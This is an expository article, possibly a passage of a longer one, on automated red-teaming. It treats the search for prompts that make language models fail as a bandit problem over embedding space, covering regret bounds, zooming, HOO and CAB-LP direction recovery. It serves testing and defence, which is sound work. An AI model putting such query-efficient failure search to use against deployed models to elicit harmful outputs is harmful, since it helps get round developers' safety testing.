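# Low-dimensional bandit search for a model's failure regions in prompt-embedding space

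## Red-teaming as a search with a limited number of queries

Red-teaming an AI model means testing it to find inputs that make it behave badly, so that its developers can fix the faults before users encounter them. In automated red-teaming, a program chooses the inputs. The program can run thousands of tests, but each one requires running the model under test and often a second model that grades the answer. The query budget is the number of runs the tester can make.

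Random sampling wastes most of the query budget. In *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 20,000 prompts from a pool of a million machine-written utterances and sent them to the chatbot BlenderBot-3B. About 0.8 percent of the prompts produced an offensive reply.

Methods from bandit theory, the mathematics of choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, may find failures with fewer queries. A program can represent each prompt as a point in a space of several hundred dimensions. Searching such a space generally takes too many queries to be feasible. But if the model's failures depend on only a few directions in the space, the search may need only about as many queries as searching a space with that few dimensions.

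### One test, step by step

Lee and colleagues' system, Bayesian red teaming, is a simple example of the loop. Suppose the program picks the prompt "Can you help me write to my landlord about the heating?" from its pool. A sentence encoder, a separate and much smaller model, converts the prompt into a list of d numbers, the prompt embedding x. The tested model answers the prompt. A judge, in this case a trained classifier, then gives the prompt and answer a failure score between −1 and 1, where any score above zero counts as a failure.

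The program stores the prompt's embedding and score, then refits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the score at untried points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. It uses the predictions and uncertainties to choose the most useful remaining prompt to test next, and repeats the loop until it runs out of queries.

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, fills the same roles differently. An "auditor" model holds whole conversations with the tested model, and a judge model grades the transcripts for traits such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri to assess each of its Claude models since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri's auditor starts from instructions that researchers write in ordinary language, while a search over embeddings starts from the positions and scores of earlier prompts.

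Scores are noisy. Most language models sample their answers, so the same prompt can score 0.1 on one run and 0.7 on the next, and a judge can also give the same answer different scores. The search therefore targets the expected failure score r(x), the average over many repetitions.

### Two kinds of embedding

A language model's software first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model's first layer replaces each token with an input vector, which is a list of numbers. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) examines four open models. In one of them, Mistral 7B, each token becomes 4,096 numbers, so a 20-token prompt becomes 81,920. A tester who has the model's weights can feed in any vectors, including ones that match no token, but this isn't possible through a public interface alone.

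The alternative is a separate text encoder. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical one from Google. It passes the tokens through a 24-layer network, averages the resulting vectors into one, and applies two linear maps to produce an embedding of 768 numbers, however long the text is. The ambient dimension d, which is the number of values in the embedding, is therefore 768. Training moves the embeddings of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

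This kind of encoder works with any tested model because the tester runs the encoder separately. But the tested model does not receive the embedding, so two prompts with almost the same embedding may still produce different answers because the encoder has discarded a detail that affects the tested model's answer. These differences act like noise in the search, but repeating the same prompt does not average them out.

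Under either kind of embedding, real prompts remain separate points. *Manifold of Failure* (2026), a study that maps the failures of language models, treats the set of prompts as discrete and defines smoothness only by distances in an encoder's embedding space. There are infinitely many points between the embeddings of two prompts, and most of them don't correspond to any text.

### What a direction is

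A direction in embedding space is a list of d numbers a = (a₁, …, a_d) with length one. The position of a prompt along it is a single number, the weighted sum

a·x = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_d x_d.

Some directions have a meaning that people can name. In word embeddings, for example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so one direction roughly captures gender. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reviews how far such findings extend, and the evidence is mixed. GloVe word embeddings solved 75 percent of the analogies in an early test but fewer than 30 percent in a larger one. Language models also represent some features, such as the days of the week, as circles, which no single direction can describe.

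The example below uses formality and length, and there is some evidence that each corresponds to a direction in embedding space. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) derives a formality direction from the differences between plainer and more formal words, using pairs such as "test" and "verify" or "highest" and "paramount". For length, *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) compares online comments with the average direction of all comments in the collection. Under the sentence encoder BGE, a comment's alignment with that direction has a correlation of 0.60 with the logarithm of its length. The relation is clear but accounts for only a little over a third of the variance.

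### Bandits and regret

The word "bandit" refers to slot machines. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payoffs and must divide a limited number of plays between trying new machines and returning to the one that has paid best so far. In a continuum-armed bandit, the machines, or arms, are the points of a continuous space. Agrawal first formulated the one-dimensional version in 1995, according to *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (2013).

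In each round t = 1, …, n the player chooses a point x_t and receives the reward r(x_t) plus random noise. For a red team, the reward is the failure score and n is the query budget. The usual yardstick is regret, the expected reward lost by not having played the best point x* every time:

R(n) = E[ (r(x*) − r(x₁)) + … + (r(x*) − r(x_n)) ].

If the highest expected score of any prompt is 0.9, and three queries go to points with expected scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the regret is 0.7 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.1. When regret grows more slowly than the number of queries n, the average regret per query shrinks towards zero, so in the long run the player's average score approaches that of someone who knew the highest-scoring prompt from the start.

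Low regret means that the search has collected a lot of reward, but a red team may have a different goal. A more modest one is falsification, a term used by engineers who test aircraft and self-driving cars. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines it as finding an input that makes the system violate its specification. One such input is enough, regardless of how the other queries scored. A more ambitious goal is to map every failure region, which means finding all inputs whose expected score exceeds a chosen threshold. A developer who wants to know what to repair needs something close to this map.

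A search can do well on one of these goals and badly on the other. A program that finds one failing prompt at query 50 and repeats it for the remaining 9,950 has very low regret but has revealed only one fault. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes the same weakness in falsification methods, which tend to settle on one failure and leave the rest of the space unexplored. Bayesian red teaming counters this by penalizing prompts that resemble failures already found. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that a search designed to describe all failures also finds individual ones along the way. Such a search generally needs more queries, because it must also establish where the model behaves well.

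### Smoothness, and why it is not enough

A query is useful beyond the point it tests only if nearby points have similar scores. The usual way to state this is the Lipschitz condition: for some constant L and any two points x and y,

|r(x) − r(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them. Suppose L = 2 and a prompt has an expected score of 0.1. Then no point within a distance of 0.2 can have an expected score above 0.5. If 0.5 is the threshold for failure, the tester can cross off the whole ball around that prompt.

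For some models the condition follows from the architecture. CLIP-type vision-language classifiers label an image by comparing its embedding with the embedding of a text prompt for each class. The raw class scores are linear in the prompt embedding, and *How Much Data Is Enough?* (2025) uses this linearity to derive an explicit Lipschitz constant. There is no such simple derivation for chatbots, but one can measure how sharply their output changes with the input. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) moves a model's input from one word to another in 40 steps, for example from "apples" to "bananas" in the question "Are apples red?", and records the steepest change in the output along the way.

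Robinson and colleagues give a reason to expect steep places. They tested the token vectors of four open models and found that the neighbourhoods of many tokens are irregular, with sharp points or abrupt changes of dimension. They infer that when two prompts have the same meaning, the one containing such a token will tend to get the less stable response. Their tests covered only the geometry of the vectors, and they rely on a mathematical argument to link it to the model's behaviour. If that argument is right, L may be finite but so large that the ball a tester can rule out around one prompt contains no other prompt.

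Even a modest L does not rescue the search when d is large. The simplest strategy for a Lipschitz reward cuts each axis into m equal parts, treats the resulting m^d cells as separate slot machines, and runs an ordinary bandit algorithm on them. Its regret has two sources. Because the best point may lie anywhere inside its cell, the player loses up to L/m per round, or nL/m in all. Learning which cell is best costs on the order of √(n·m^d). A finer grid shrinks the loss inside the cells and inflates the cost of learning. The two balance when m is about n^(1/(d+2)), with L held fixed, and the total is then of the order

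n^((d+1)/(d+2)).

No algorithm improves on this rate across all Lipschitz rewards. Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu proved in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (2011) that for every strategy and large enough n, some reward function with Lipschitz constant L causes a regret of at least 0.15 · L^(d/(d+2)) · n^((d+1)/(d+2)). The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example of this kind of function, which is flat except for a small bump around a single point. Queries on the flat part don't reveal where the bump is, so the player has to visit the cells more or less one by one.

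Dividing the rate by n gives the average loss per query, which falls as n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving this average takes 2^(d+2) times as many queries.

| Ambient dimension d | Grid cells at five per axis | Worst-case regret rate | Budget increase that halves the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | n^(3/4) | 16 times |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | n^(11/12) | 4,096 times |
| 768 | about 6.4 × 10^536 | n^(769/770) | about 6 × 10^231 times |

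This growth is the curse of dimensionality. It affects the search for a single failure just as much, since a failure region the size of one cell could be in any cell.

These figures describe the worst case, and real failure scores are evidently easier to search. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026) compress text embeddings from 768 dimensions to 10 and let a bandit choose 10,000 tests. With five cells per axis, ten dimensions still give nearly a thousand cells for every test, yet their system finds failures far more often than random choice does. So the scores must have some structure beyond smoothness, or failures must be common enough for a coarse search to find them.

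### A score that depends on few directions

One candidate for that structure has a precise form. Tyagi, Stich and Gärtner (2013), in *Stochastic Continuum Armed Bandit Problem of Few Linear Parameters in High Dimensions*, assume that the expected reward is

r(x) = g(Ax),

where A is a matrix with k rows and d columns, and k is much smaller than d. Each row of A is a direction. Multiplying A by x reduces the d numbers of the embedding to k numbers, the positions of the prompt along those directions. The link function g turns these k numbers into the expected score. The number k is the effective dimension. (Other notions of low dimension exist, such as the dimension of the set near which real prompts lie, and they affect the cost of search differently.)

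Suppose a hypothetical model fails only when a prompt is both very formal and very long. The embedding has 768 numbers, and A has two rows, one for formality and one for length, scaled so that prompts range from 0 to 1 on each. The link function g(u₁, u₂) is close to 1 when formality u₁ and length u₂ both exceed 0.8, and falls smoothly to 0 elsewhere. A long, formal letter to a landlord and an equally long and formal essay on tax law get the same expected score, because the subject has no effect. A prompt can change in the other 766 directions without changing its expected score.

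A tester who knew the two directions could divide each into five parts and try a prompt from each of the 25 cells, repeating each a few times to average out the noise. The failures all lie in one corner cell. For a tester who knew only that the embedding has 768 dimensions, the last row of the table would apply. Tyagi and colleagues show that, under further conditions on g, a player who doesn't initially know A can still achieve a regret that grows roughly as n^((k+1)/(k+2)), with k in place of d in the exponent. The ambient dimension d affects this regret only through a multiplying factor that grows polynomially with d.

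### Three questions

Whether a red team can use this result depends on three questions, and a favourable answer to one does not settle the others.

The formal-and-long model is made up, and a real model's failure score may not depend on so few directions. A real model may have dozens of unrelated faults, each with its own directions, so k for the whole score may be large even if each fault is simple. The relevant features also need not be linear, as the circle of weekdays shows.

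Finding the directions that matter may use up all the available queries, even if there are only two. In the example, casual prompts score near zero whatever their length, and short prompts score near zero whatever their tone. Until the search tries a prompt that is both formal and long, its scores give almost no evidence that either property matters.

The points that the search selects cannot always be turned back into prompts. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained networks to reconstruct instructions of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings, and recovered between 11.1 and 24.5 percent of them exactly, depending on the encoder. Most of the other reconstructions stayed close in meaning, which may be enough if the failure region is wide. But those embeddings all came from real texts, whereas a search that moves freely through the space can pick a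 point that no text produces. The nearest real prompt may then lie outside the failure region.

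## What low dimension can mean, and what each meaning does to the cost of search

Researchers use "dimension" for several properties of a search problem, and the same problem can be low-dimensional in one sense and high-dimensional in another. The effective dimension k is the number of directions on which the failure score depends. The data dimension is the dimension of the set of embeddings that real prompts produce, regardless of how the tested model responds to them. The zooming dimension describes how much space the points with near-best scores take up. A fourth measure is the number of dimensions a randomly placed flat slice of the space needs before it usually contains a failure.

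The best-known general bandit guarantees use the zooming dimension. For a score that depends on few directions, that number is usually close to d.

### Where real prompts lie

A crumpled sheet of paper in a room is a two-dimensional set, although it takes three numbers to locate each point on it. Embeddings of real text also form a set with fewer dimensions than the number of coordinates. To estimate that dimension, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 Wikipedia passages and compared each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is often much further away than the first in a low-dimensional set, while the two distances are nearly equal in a high-dimensional one. For instruction-following encoders that output between 1,024 and 4,096 numbers, the estimated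 dimension ranged from about 11 to 81. It depended heavily on the instruction. For one encoder, the estimate was 16 with an instruction to prepare the texts for clustering and 81 with an instruction to treat them as search queries.

The variations of a single text also span few dimensions. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) generated variations of medical abstracts with several language models. For Llama-3.2-1B, their estimated intrinsic dimension was between 4 and 32 in a 768-dimensional embedding space, depending on how randomly the model sampled. All such estimates are rough, and according to *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025), they change with the encoder.

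A low data dimension helps a search that tests only real prompts. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* defines the covering dimension of a set as the smallest m for which about δ^(−m) pieces of diameter δ cover it, for every δ. The fixed-grid strategy then has a regret of about n^((m+1)/(m+2)), with m in place of d. If m is 20, halving the average loss takes about 4 million (2^22) times as many queries. This is far below the factor of roughly 10^231 for d = 768, but still impractical.

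We can't infer from the data dimension how the score varies. A model may react to one feature of a prompt or to all of them. Even if the data lie on a 20-dimensional set, k can exceed 20, because a curved set can bend through hundreds of linear directions.

### The zooming algorithm

A fixed grid covers low-scoring parts of the space as finely as high-scoring ones. The zooming algorithm, also from *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces*, refines its grid only where the scores are high.

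Suppose that scores lie between 0 and 1, that the Lipschitz constant L is 1, and that no two prompts are more than a distance of 1 apart. The algorithm works in phases. Phase i lasts 2^i queries and starts from nothing, with an empty list of active prompts. A prompt that has had N tests in the current phase has an average score and a confidence radius

ρ = √(8i / (1 + N)).

With high probability, the average is within ρ of the expected score. The algorithm also uses ρ as a distance. A prompt's tests can't yet separate it from its neighbours within ρ, so it stands in for, or "covers", all of them. Each query then takes two steps:

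- *Activation.* If some prompt lies outside the balls of all active prompts, the algorithm adds one such prompt to the list.
- *Selection.* It tests the active prompt with the highest index, which is the average score plus 2ρ. One ρ allows for noise, and the other allows for a better prompt elsewhere in the ball.

Phase 13, for example, has 8,192 queries. The first prompt starts with a radius of √104, about 10.2, and covers everything. Its radius falls to 1 after 103 tests, and only then can a second prompt join the list. If the first prompt has averaged 0.1, its index is 2.1, while the second prompt's starts at 20.4, so the second prompt gets the next tests. High-scoring prompts keep getting tests, so their balls shrink and new prompts can be added between them. Low-scoring prompts stop being tested while their balls are still large, which keeps nearby prompts off the list. At 103 tests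 each, fewer than 80 prompts could reach a radius of 1 in the whole phase, so the guarantee below is mainly about much longer searches.

The regret bound follows from two facts. Ignoring logarithms, the algorithm tests a prompt whose expected score falls short of the best by δ at most about 1/δ² times, which adds at most about 1/δ to the regret. Any two active prompts with shortfalls between δ/2 and δ are more than δ/6 apart, so a set of diameter δ/6 contains at most one of them, and their number is at most the number of such sets needed to cover all points with shortfalls in that range.

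The zooming dimension measures that number. It is the smallest z ≥ 0 such that, for every δ between 0 and 1, at most c·δ^(−z) sets of diameter below δ/8 cover the points whose shortfall is between δ/2 and δ, where c is a fixed constant. Prompts with shortfalls near δ therefore cost about δ^(−z) · 1/δ in total, and those with smaller shortfalls cost at most nδ. The two balance when δ is about n^(−1/(z+2)), and the regret is about

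n^((z+1)/(z+2)).

This is the grid's formula with z in place of d, and the algorithm does not need to know z. The gain over the grid can be large. *A Lipschitz Bandits Approach for Continuous Hyperparameter Optimization* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. The points within δ of the best form an interval of length δ. The number of intervals needed to cover it, each with length proportional to δ, does not grow as δ shrinks, so z is 0. A smooth, rounded peak in d dimensions is flatter at the top, so more points are nearly as good as the best, and z is d/2.

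### Hierarchical optimistic optimization

To run the zooming algorithm, one must be able to find a point that no ball covers, which can be hard in practice. Hierarchical optimistic optimization, or HOO, replaces the balls with a binary tree. Bubeck, Munos and colleagues (2011), in *X-Armed Bandits*, describe it as follows. The root of the tree is the whole space, and each node's region splits into two halves, for instance across its longest side. For each node at depth h that it has already visited, HOO computes

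U = average score in the region + √(2 ln n / N) + ν·q^h,

where n is the number of queries so far, N is how many of them fell in the region, and ν and q < 1 are settings that the user chooses. The square root allows for noise. The last term allows for variation inside the region, which shrinks as regions get smaller.

HOO then tightens these values from the bottom of the tree up. Each node's final value B is its own U or the larger of its two children's B values, whichever is smaller. Unvisited nodes have an infinite B. To choose a query, HOO starts at the root, repeatedly moves to the child with the higher B until it reaches an unvisited node, and tests any point in that node's region. The tree therefore grows deeper where scores are high than it does elsewhere.

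The regret again has the form n^((z+1)/(z+2)), up to logarithmic factors, but z is now the near-optimality dimension. It measures how fast the number of separate balls of radius ε that fit among the points whose values are within a multiple of ε of the best grows as ε shrinks. In ordinary metric spaces it usually equals the zooming dimension.

A search can need many queries even when z is small. For a quadratic peak, with settings that match its shape, Bubeck and colleagues get z = 0 and a regret of order √n, ignoring logarithmic factors, in any number of dimensions. But the bound also contains the factor 128^(d/4), which is about 185,000 at d = 10. They consider exponential growth in d natural, since the search has to find the peak before it can climb it. The tree illustrates the difficulty, since halving the range of every coordinate once in a 768-dimensional embedding takes 768 levels,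 and a search with 10,000 queries visits at most 10,000 nodes.

### Why fewer relevant directions make the zooming bound worse

It would be natural to expect a small k to bring a small z. For a score with a cone-shaped peak, the opposite happens. Let

r(x) = max(0, 0.9 − ‖Ax − u*‖),

where the k rows of A are perpendicular directions of length one and u* is the worst combination of positions along them, from the developer's point of view. The expected score falls in proportion to the distance from u*, and the other d − k directions have no effect.

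The best points are those with Ax = u*. This condition fixes k numbers and leaves d − k free. In a three-dimensional space, the best points form a flat sheet if k is 1 and a line if k is 2. The points within δ of the best score form a slab around that set, which is about δ thick in the k relevant directions and spans the whole space in the others. Covering the slab with cubes of side δ takes a fixed number across the thickness and about 1/δ along each of the long directions, or about δ^(−(d−k)) cubes in total. The zooming dimension is therefore d − k.

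This fits a general result in *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* for rewards that fall off with distance from an unknown target set. The zooming dimension is then at most the dimension of the set, or a multiple of it when the peak has another shape. (For a rounded, quadratic peak the slab is thicker, and the same count gives d − k/2.)

With z = d − k, the regret guarantee becomes n^((d−k+1)/(d−k+2)). If all 768 directions matter, the cone has a single best point, z is 0 and the rate is √n. If only two matter, the rate is n^(767/768), and halving the average loss takes 2^768 times as many queries, a quarter of the factor for the fixed grid. This kind of theorem doesn't help a red team that wants one good failure and doesn't care about regret, because the number of queries that Feng and colleagues guarantee is enough to find a single near-best point also grows exponentially with the zooming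 dimension.

The algorithm explores the whole length of the slab because it measures distance in the full embedding space. Two letters that are equally formal and equally long may be far apart there because one concerns heating and the other tax, so the algorithm can't apply what it learns from one to the other. If the tester measured distance by ‖Ax − Ay‖ instead, all the best prompts would coincide, the zooming dimension would drop to 0, and k would replace d even in the worst-case rate. HOO and the zooming algorithm both accept such a distance, but the tester must first learn A, which takes additional work.

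### Random sampling becomes cheaper

A failure region that constrains only a few coordinates can fill enough of the space for random sampling to find it. Suppose the embedding space is the unit cube, with every coordinate between 0 and 1, and the model fails when three particular coordinates are each within 0.1 of a target value between 0.1 and 0.9. The failure region then fills 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 of the cube, so uniform random sampling finds a failure after 125 queries on average, whether the cube has 3 dimensions or 768. The tester doesn't need to know how many coordinates matter or which ones.

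After 125 queries, the average number needed, there is still a 37 percent chance of having found nothing. A 95 percent chance of success takes 373 queries. If the target is in a corner of the cube, only half of each interval lies inside the cube, and the average rises to 1,000. The calculation also assumes that the search space is a cube, because in a high-dimensional ball the positions along any one direction cluster near the middle.

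For a space of ten dimensions, the two approaches compare as follows:

| Directions that matter (k) | Zooming dimension, cone-shaped peak | Zooming regret guarantee | Share of the cube within 0.1 on all k | Average random queries to hit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | n^(10/11) | 0.2 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | n^(8/9) | 0.008 | 125 |
| 5 | 5 | n^(6/7) | 0.00032 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 0 | n^(1/2) | about 10^−7 | 9,765,625 |

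A large zooming dimension means that many points are nearly as good as the best, which makes the exact best hard to identify but a good one easy to find by random sampling. Han, Feng and Wang (2024) call these effects the curse and the blessing of the zooming dimension in *From Random Search to Bandit Learning in Metric Measure Spaces*. They measure the blessing with a scattering dimension s, defined so that in any ball containing the best point, the chance that a random point scores in the top fraction α of the ball's range of scores is at least of the order α^s. Without noise, the gap between the best score among n random points and the maximum then shrinks at a rate of about n^(−1/s).

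Their worked example is a single peak whose score falls with the p-th power of distance from the peak. Its zooming dimension is d(p−1)/p and its scattering dimension is d/p, which add up to d. The two dimensions also add up to d for the cone-shaped slab, where the zooming dimension is d − k and the scattering dimension is k. With k = 3, random search needs eight times as many queries to halve its remaining shortfall.

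Pure random sampling never returns to a good prompt, so its regret grows in proportion to n. A simple remedy is to draw m prompts at random and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on only those. This is the infinitely many-armed bandit, in which no distance between arms is known. *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits* (2025) states the usual assumption, that a random arm is within x of the best with probability of order x^β. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) calls β the key parameter, since a smaller β means the player needs to draw fewer arms.

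For the cone-shaped slab in the cube, β is k. The best of m random prompts falls short of the optimum by about m^(−1/k), which adds about n·m^(−1/k) to the regret over the whole search. Sorting out the m prompts adds about m, at least for k ≥ 2, because most of them are clearly bad and need few tests to rule out. The two terms balance when m is about n^(k/(k+1)), and the total regret is of the same order, up to logarithms. For k = 3 this is n^(3/4) in any number of dimensions.

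### What the newest bounds say

That result seems to make the zooming guarantee look merely pessimistic. Potfer and Perchet (2026), in *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit*, show that there is more to it. Their algorithm covers the space with test points, discards those that are clearly worse than the best, and repeats on what remains at half the spacing. Up to a logarithm, its regret is at most a constant times

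∫ dx / Δ(x)^(d+1),

where Δ(x) is the shortfall of point x, and a cut-off stops the integrand from growing without limit near the best points. The bound takes in the whole shape of the score, where the zooming dimension only describes how the near-best set behaves at ever finer scales.

They also prove a lower bound for any algorithm that keeps the worst-case rate n^((d+1)/(d+2)) on every Lipschitz reward. The bound has the same integral, taken over points with shortfalls above about n^(−1/(d+2)). For the cone-shaped slab, the integral comes to about n^((d−k+1)/(d+2)), or n^(767/770) when d is 768 and k is 2. An algorithm with the full worst-case guarantee therefore does badly on the slab, because it has to keep checking for a narrow peak elsewhere. The random-draw method avoids this by giving up that guarantee. If the model's only fault were a tiny region defined by all 768 numbers, a few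 thousand random prompts would miss it.

Potfer and Perchet improve on the zooming rate only when the set of best points has a larger dimension than the zooming dimension. For the cone-shaped slab, both dimensions are d − k, so there is no improvement. There is one when the top is a solid plateau, which is plausible if a judge gives every clear failure the maximum score. The set of best points then has dimension d, and with straight sides the zooming dimension is d − 1, because only the shell around the plateau counts toward it. The exponent improves from d/(d+1) to d/(d+2). Under mild conditions, the dimension of the set of best points can exceed the zooming dimension by at most one, so the improvement is always modest.

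Less noisy judges would not improve the worst-case regret rate much either. *Cumulative Regret Analysis of the Piyavskii–Shubert Algorithm in Lipschitz Bandits* (Ozaki and Liu, 2026) shows that the best worst-case regret rate without noise is n^((d−1)/d). For 768 dimensions that is n^(767/768), compared with n^(769/770) with noise.

### Plentiful failures and structured failures

The success of random sampling, or of a search inside a random slice, depends on how much of the space fails, regardless of why. In a space of dimension d, a flat slice of dimension s generally meets a flat set of dimension b when s + b is at least d. The best points of the cone-shaped score have dimension d − k, so a random slice needs only k dimensions to meet them if nothing bounds the space. But a small slice can also succeed when the score depends on every direction.

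Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022), in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, measured this for image classifiers. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. They took random slices of this image space through training images and used gradient descent within each slice to look for an image that the network would assign to a chosen different class. For a well-trained network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions were enough to reach a probability of 50 percent for every class. By the counting rule, each class region therefore has a dimension above 3,000. They call this the "effective dimension", but it describes the size of a region, not the number of directions on which a score depends. For curved regions, the rule replaces ordinary dimension with a measure of how wide the region looks from the slice's starting point.

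The finding implies that confidently classified images are plentiful, but not that the network's confidence depends on 72 directions. The slices are also little help in estimating query budgets, because gradient descent needs the network's weights, and a tester who sees only scores would have to search the 72 dimensions some other way.

Two artificial models show that k, the number of directions that matter, does not determine how many queries random sampling needs. The first divides the cube in half along each axis and alternates failure and success among the resulting cells, like a chessboard. All d coordinates matter, yet random sampling finds a failure in two queries on average. The second model fails only when a prompt's position along one direction, spread evenly from 0 to 1, falls in a certain window of width 0.0001. Here k is 1, but random sampling needs 10,000 queries on average.

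BlenderBot-3B, the chatbot that Lee and colleagues tested, gave an offensive reply to about 0.8 percent of randomly chosen prompts. This matches the share of the cube in the three-coordinate example, but a tester cannot infer from the rate alone whether those replies depend on three directions or three hundred.

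## Learning the few directions that matter and searching inside them

Several bandit algorithms use part of the query budget to estimate the directions that affect the failure score, and the rest to search among points that differ only along those directions. The first phase, called burn-in, can take far more queries than the search.

### When only a few coordinates matter

The problem is easier if each relevant direction is a coordinate axis, so that the score depends on only k of the d numbers in the embedding. Tyagi and Gärtner (2013), in *Continuum Armed Bandit Problem of Few Variables in High Dimensions*, showed that a search can then do well without identifying those k numbers.

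Suppose all d numbers lie between 0 and 1 and only one of them affects the expected score. The tester sets all d numbers to 0.2, then all of them to 0.4, and so on. The number that affects the score takes each of these values too, so the points on this diagonal line cover the full range of expected scores. The search is now one-dimensional, and for a Lipschitz score its regret is about n^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, whatever d is.

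If two coordinates matter, the tester has to vary them independently. One way to do this for d = 768 is to number the coordinates from 0 to 767 and write each number in ten binary digits. Each digit splits the coordinates into two groups, those with a 0 in that place and those with a 1. Any two coordinates differ in at least one digit, so at least one split separates them. The coordinates in a group share a value, and the tester tries every combination of five values for the two groups, which makes 25 points per split and 250 in all. These points include all 25 combinations of values for each of the 294,528 pairs of coordinates. An ordinary bandit algorithm can then treat the 250 points as slot machines.

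For general k, Tyagi and Gärtner randomly assign each coordinate to one of k groups and repeat this about 2k·e^k·ln d times so that, with high probability, every set of k coordinates falls into k different groups at least once. The regret grows as n^((k+1)/(k+2)), and d enters only through the factor (log d)^(1/(k+2)), which is about 1.6 for d = 768 and k = 2. The number of points still grows exponentially with k, reaching about 31 million for k = 5 with five values per group.

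Embeddings rarely have this structure, because a property such as formality usually affects many coordinates at once. The diagonal search can then fail completely. For example, if the score depends only on x₁ − x₂, it is the same at every point on the diagonal. In such cases, the tester has to estimate the directions that matter.

### CAB-LP, step by step

The algorithm of Tyagi and colleagues, CAB-LP, does this for scores of the form r(x) = g(Ax). It relies on a property of the gradient, the list of the d slopes of r at a point. By the chain rule,

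∇r(x) = Aᵀ∇g(Ax),

which is a weighted sum of the rows of A. Every gradient therefore lies in the k-dimensional subspace that the relevant directions span. In the model that fails on formal and long prompts, the gradient at any point is some mixture of the formality direction and the length direction. Enough different gradients reveal the whole subspace.

The tester sees only scores, but a small step from x in a direction φ gives an estimate of one slope:

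(r(x + εφ) − r(x)) / ε ≈ φ·∇r(x).

CAB-LP combines many such estimates. Its first phase has five steps, and the sixth step is the second phase.

1. Draw m base points at random from the sphere of radius 1.
2. For each base point, draw p random directions whose entries are all +1/√p or −1/√p. Test the base point and the p points a small step away from it, N times each, and average the results.
3. For each i from 1 to p, add up the i-th slope estimates of all the base points. This gives p numbers, each of which is a noisy weighted sum of the entries of one matrix. The matrix has d rows and m columns, and its columns are the gradients at the base points.
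4. Recover the matrix. The p sums alone would not determine all of its entries, but its columns lie in a k-dimensional subspace, so its rank is at most k. Among all matrices that fit the sums within a tolerance, CAB-LP picks the one with the smallest total of singular values, which favours a low rank. (The singular values measure how far the columns extend along a set of perpendicular directions.)
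5. Keep the k perpendicular directions with the largest singular values. They are the estimate of the relevant subspace.
6. Lay a grid over the estimated subspace and run a standard bandit algorithm on the grid points until the budget runs out.

### A recovery in three dimensions

Take d = 3 and k = 1. Let the hidden direction be a = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3) and the expected score r(x) = (a·x)². With so few dimensions, the tester can simply step along each axis in turn, here by ε = 0.1. At the base point (1, 0, 0), a·x is 0.667 and the score is 0.444. At (1.1, 0, 0) the score is 0.538, so the estimated slope along the first axis is 0.93. Without noise, two base points give these estimates:

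| Base point | Score | Slope along axis 1 | Slope along axis 2 | Slope along axis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.444 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.456 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.111 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.233 |

The true slopes in the first row are 0.889, 0.889 and 0.444. The estimates are slightly too high because the score curves upwards.

Both rows are close to the ratio 2 : 2 : 1, as they must be when only one direction matters. Low-rank recovery uses this regularity, so once the first row is measured, one slope at the second base point is enough to predict the other two. Scaling the first row to match the slope of 0.489 along axis 1 gives a predicted slope of 0.239 along axis 3, compared with a measured value of 0.233.

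The leading singular direction of the slopes is (0.669, 0.669, 0.325), about half a degree from a. The tester used eight queries to find it. In the second phase, the tester tries points along this direction. The point at distance 1 from the origin scores more than 0.999, and the highest score within that distance is 1.

Noise greatly increases the number of queries needed. Suppose each score has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. A slope estimate is the difference between two scores divided by 0.1, so its error has a standard deviation of 2.8, several times the slopes themselves. Reducing that to 0.05 takes 3,200 repeats at each of the eight points, or 25,600 queries. A larger step would reduce the error from noise but increase the error from curvature, which already reaches 0.044. To halve both errors, the tester has to halve the step and use 16 times as many repeats, so the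 number of repeats grows as the inverse fourth power of the error. CAB-LP's guarantee has the same scaling: its number of repeats N grows as 1/f⁴, where f is the tilt the tester will accept between the estimated subspace and the true one.

### Dividing the budget

CAB-LP's regret has three parts. The first phase adds regret of order n₁, because its n₁ queries go to random points and their neighbours. The grid search adds about n^((k+1)/(k+2)). Finally, the best point in a tilted subspace can fall short of the true best by about √k·f, and this shortfall adds to the regret on every remaining query.

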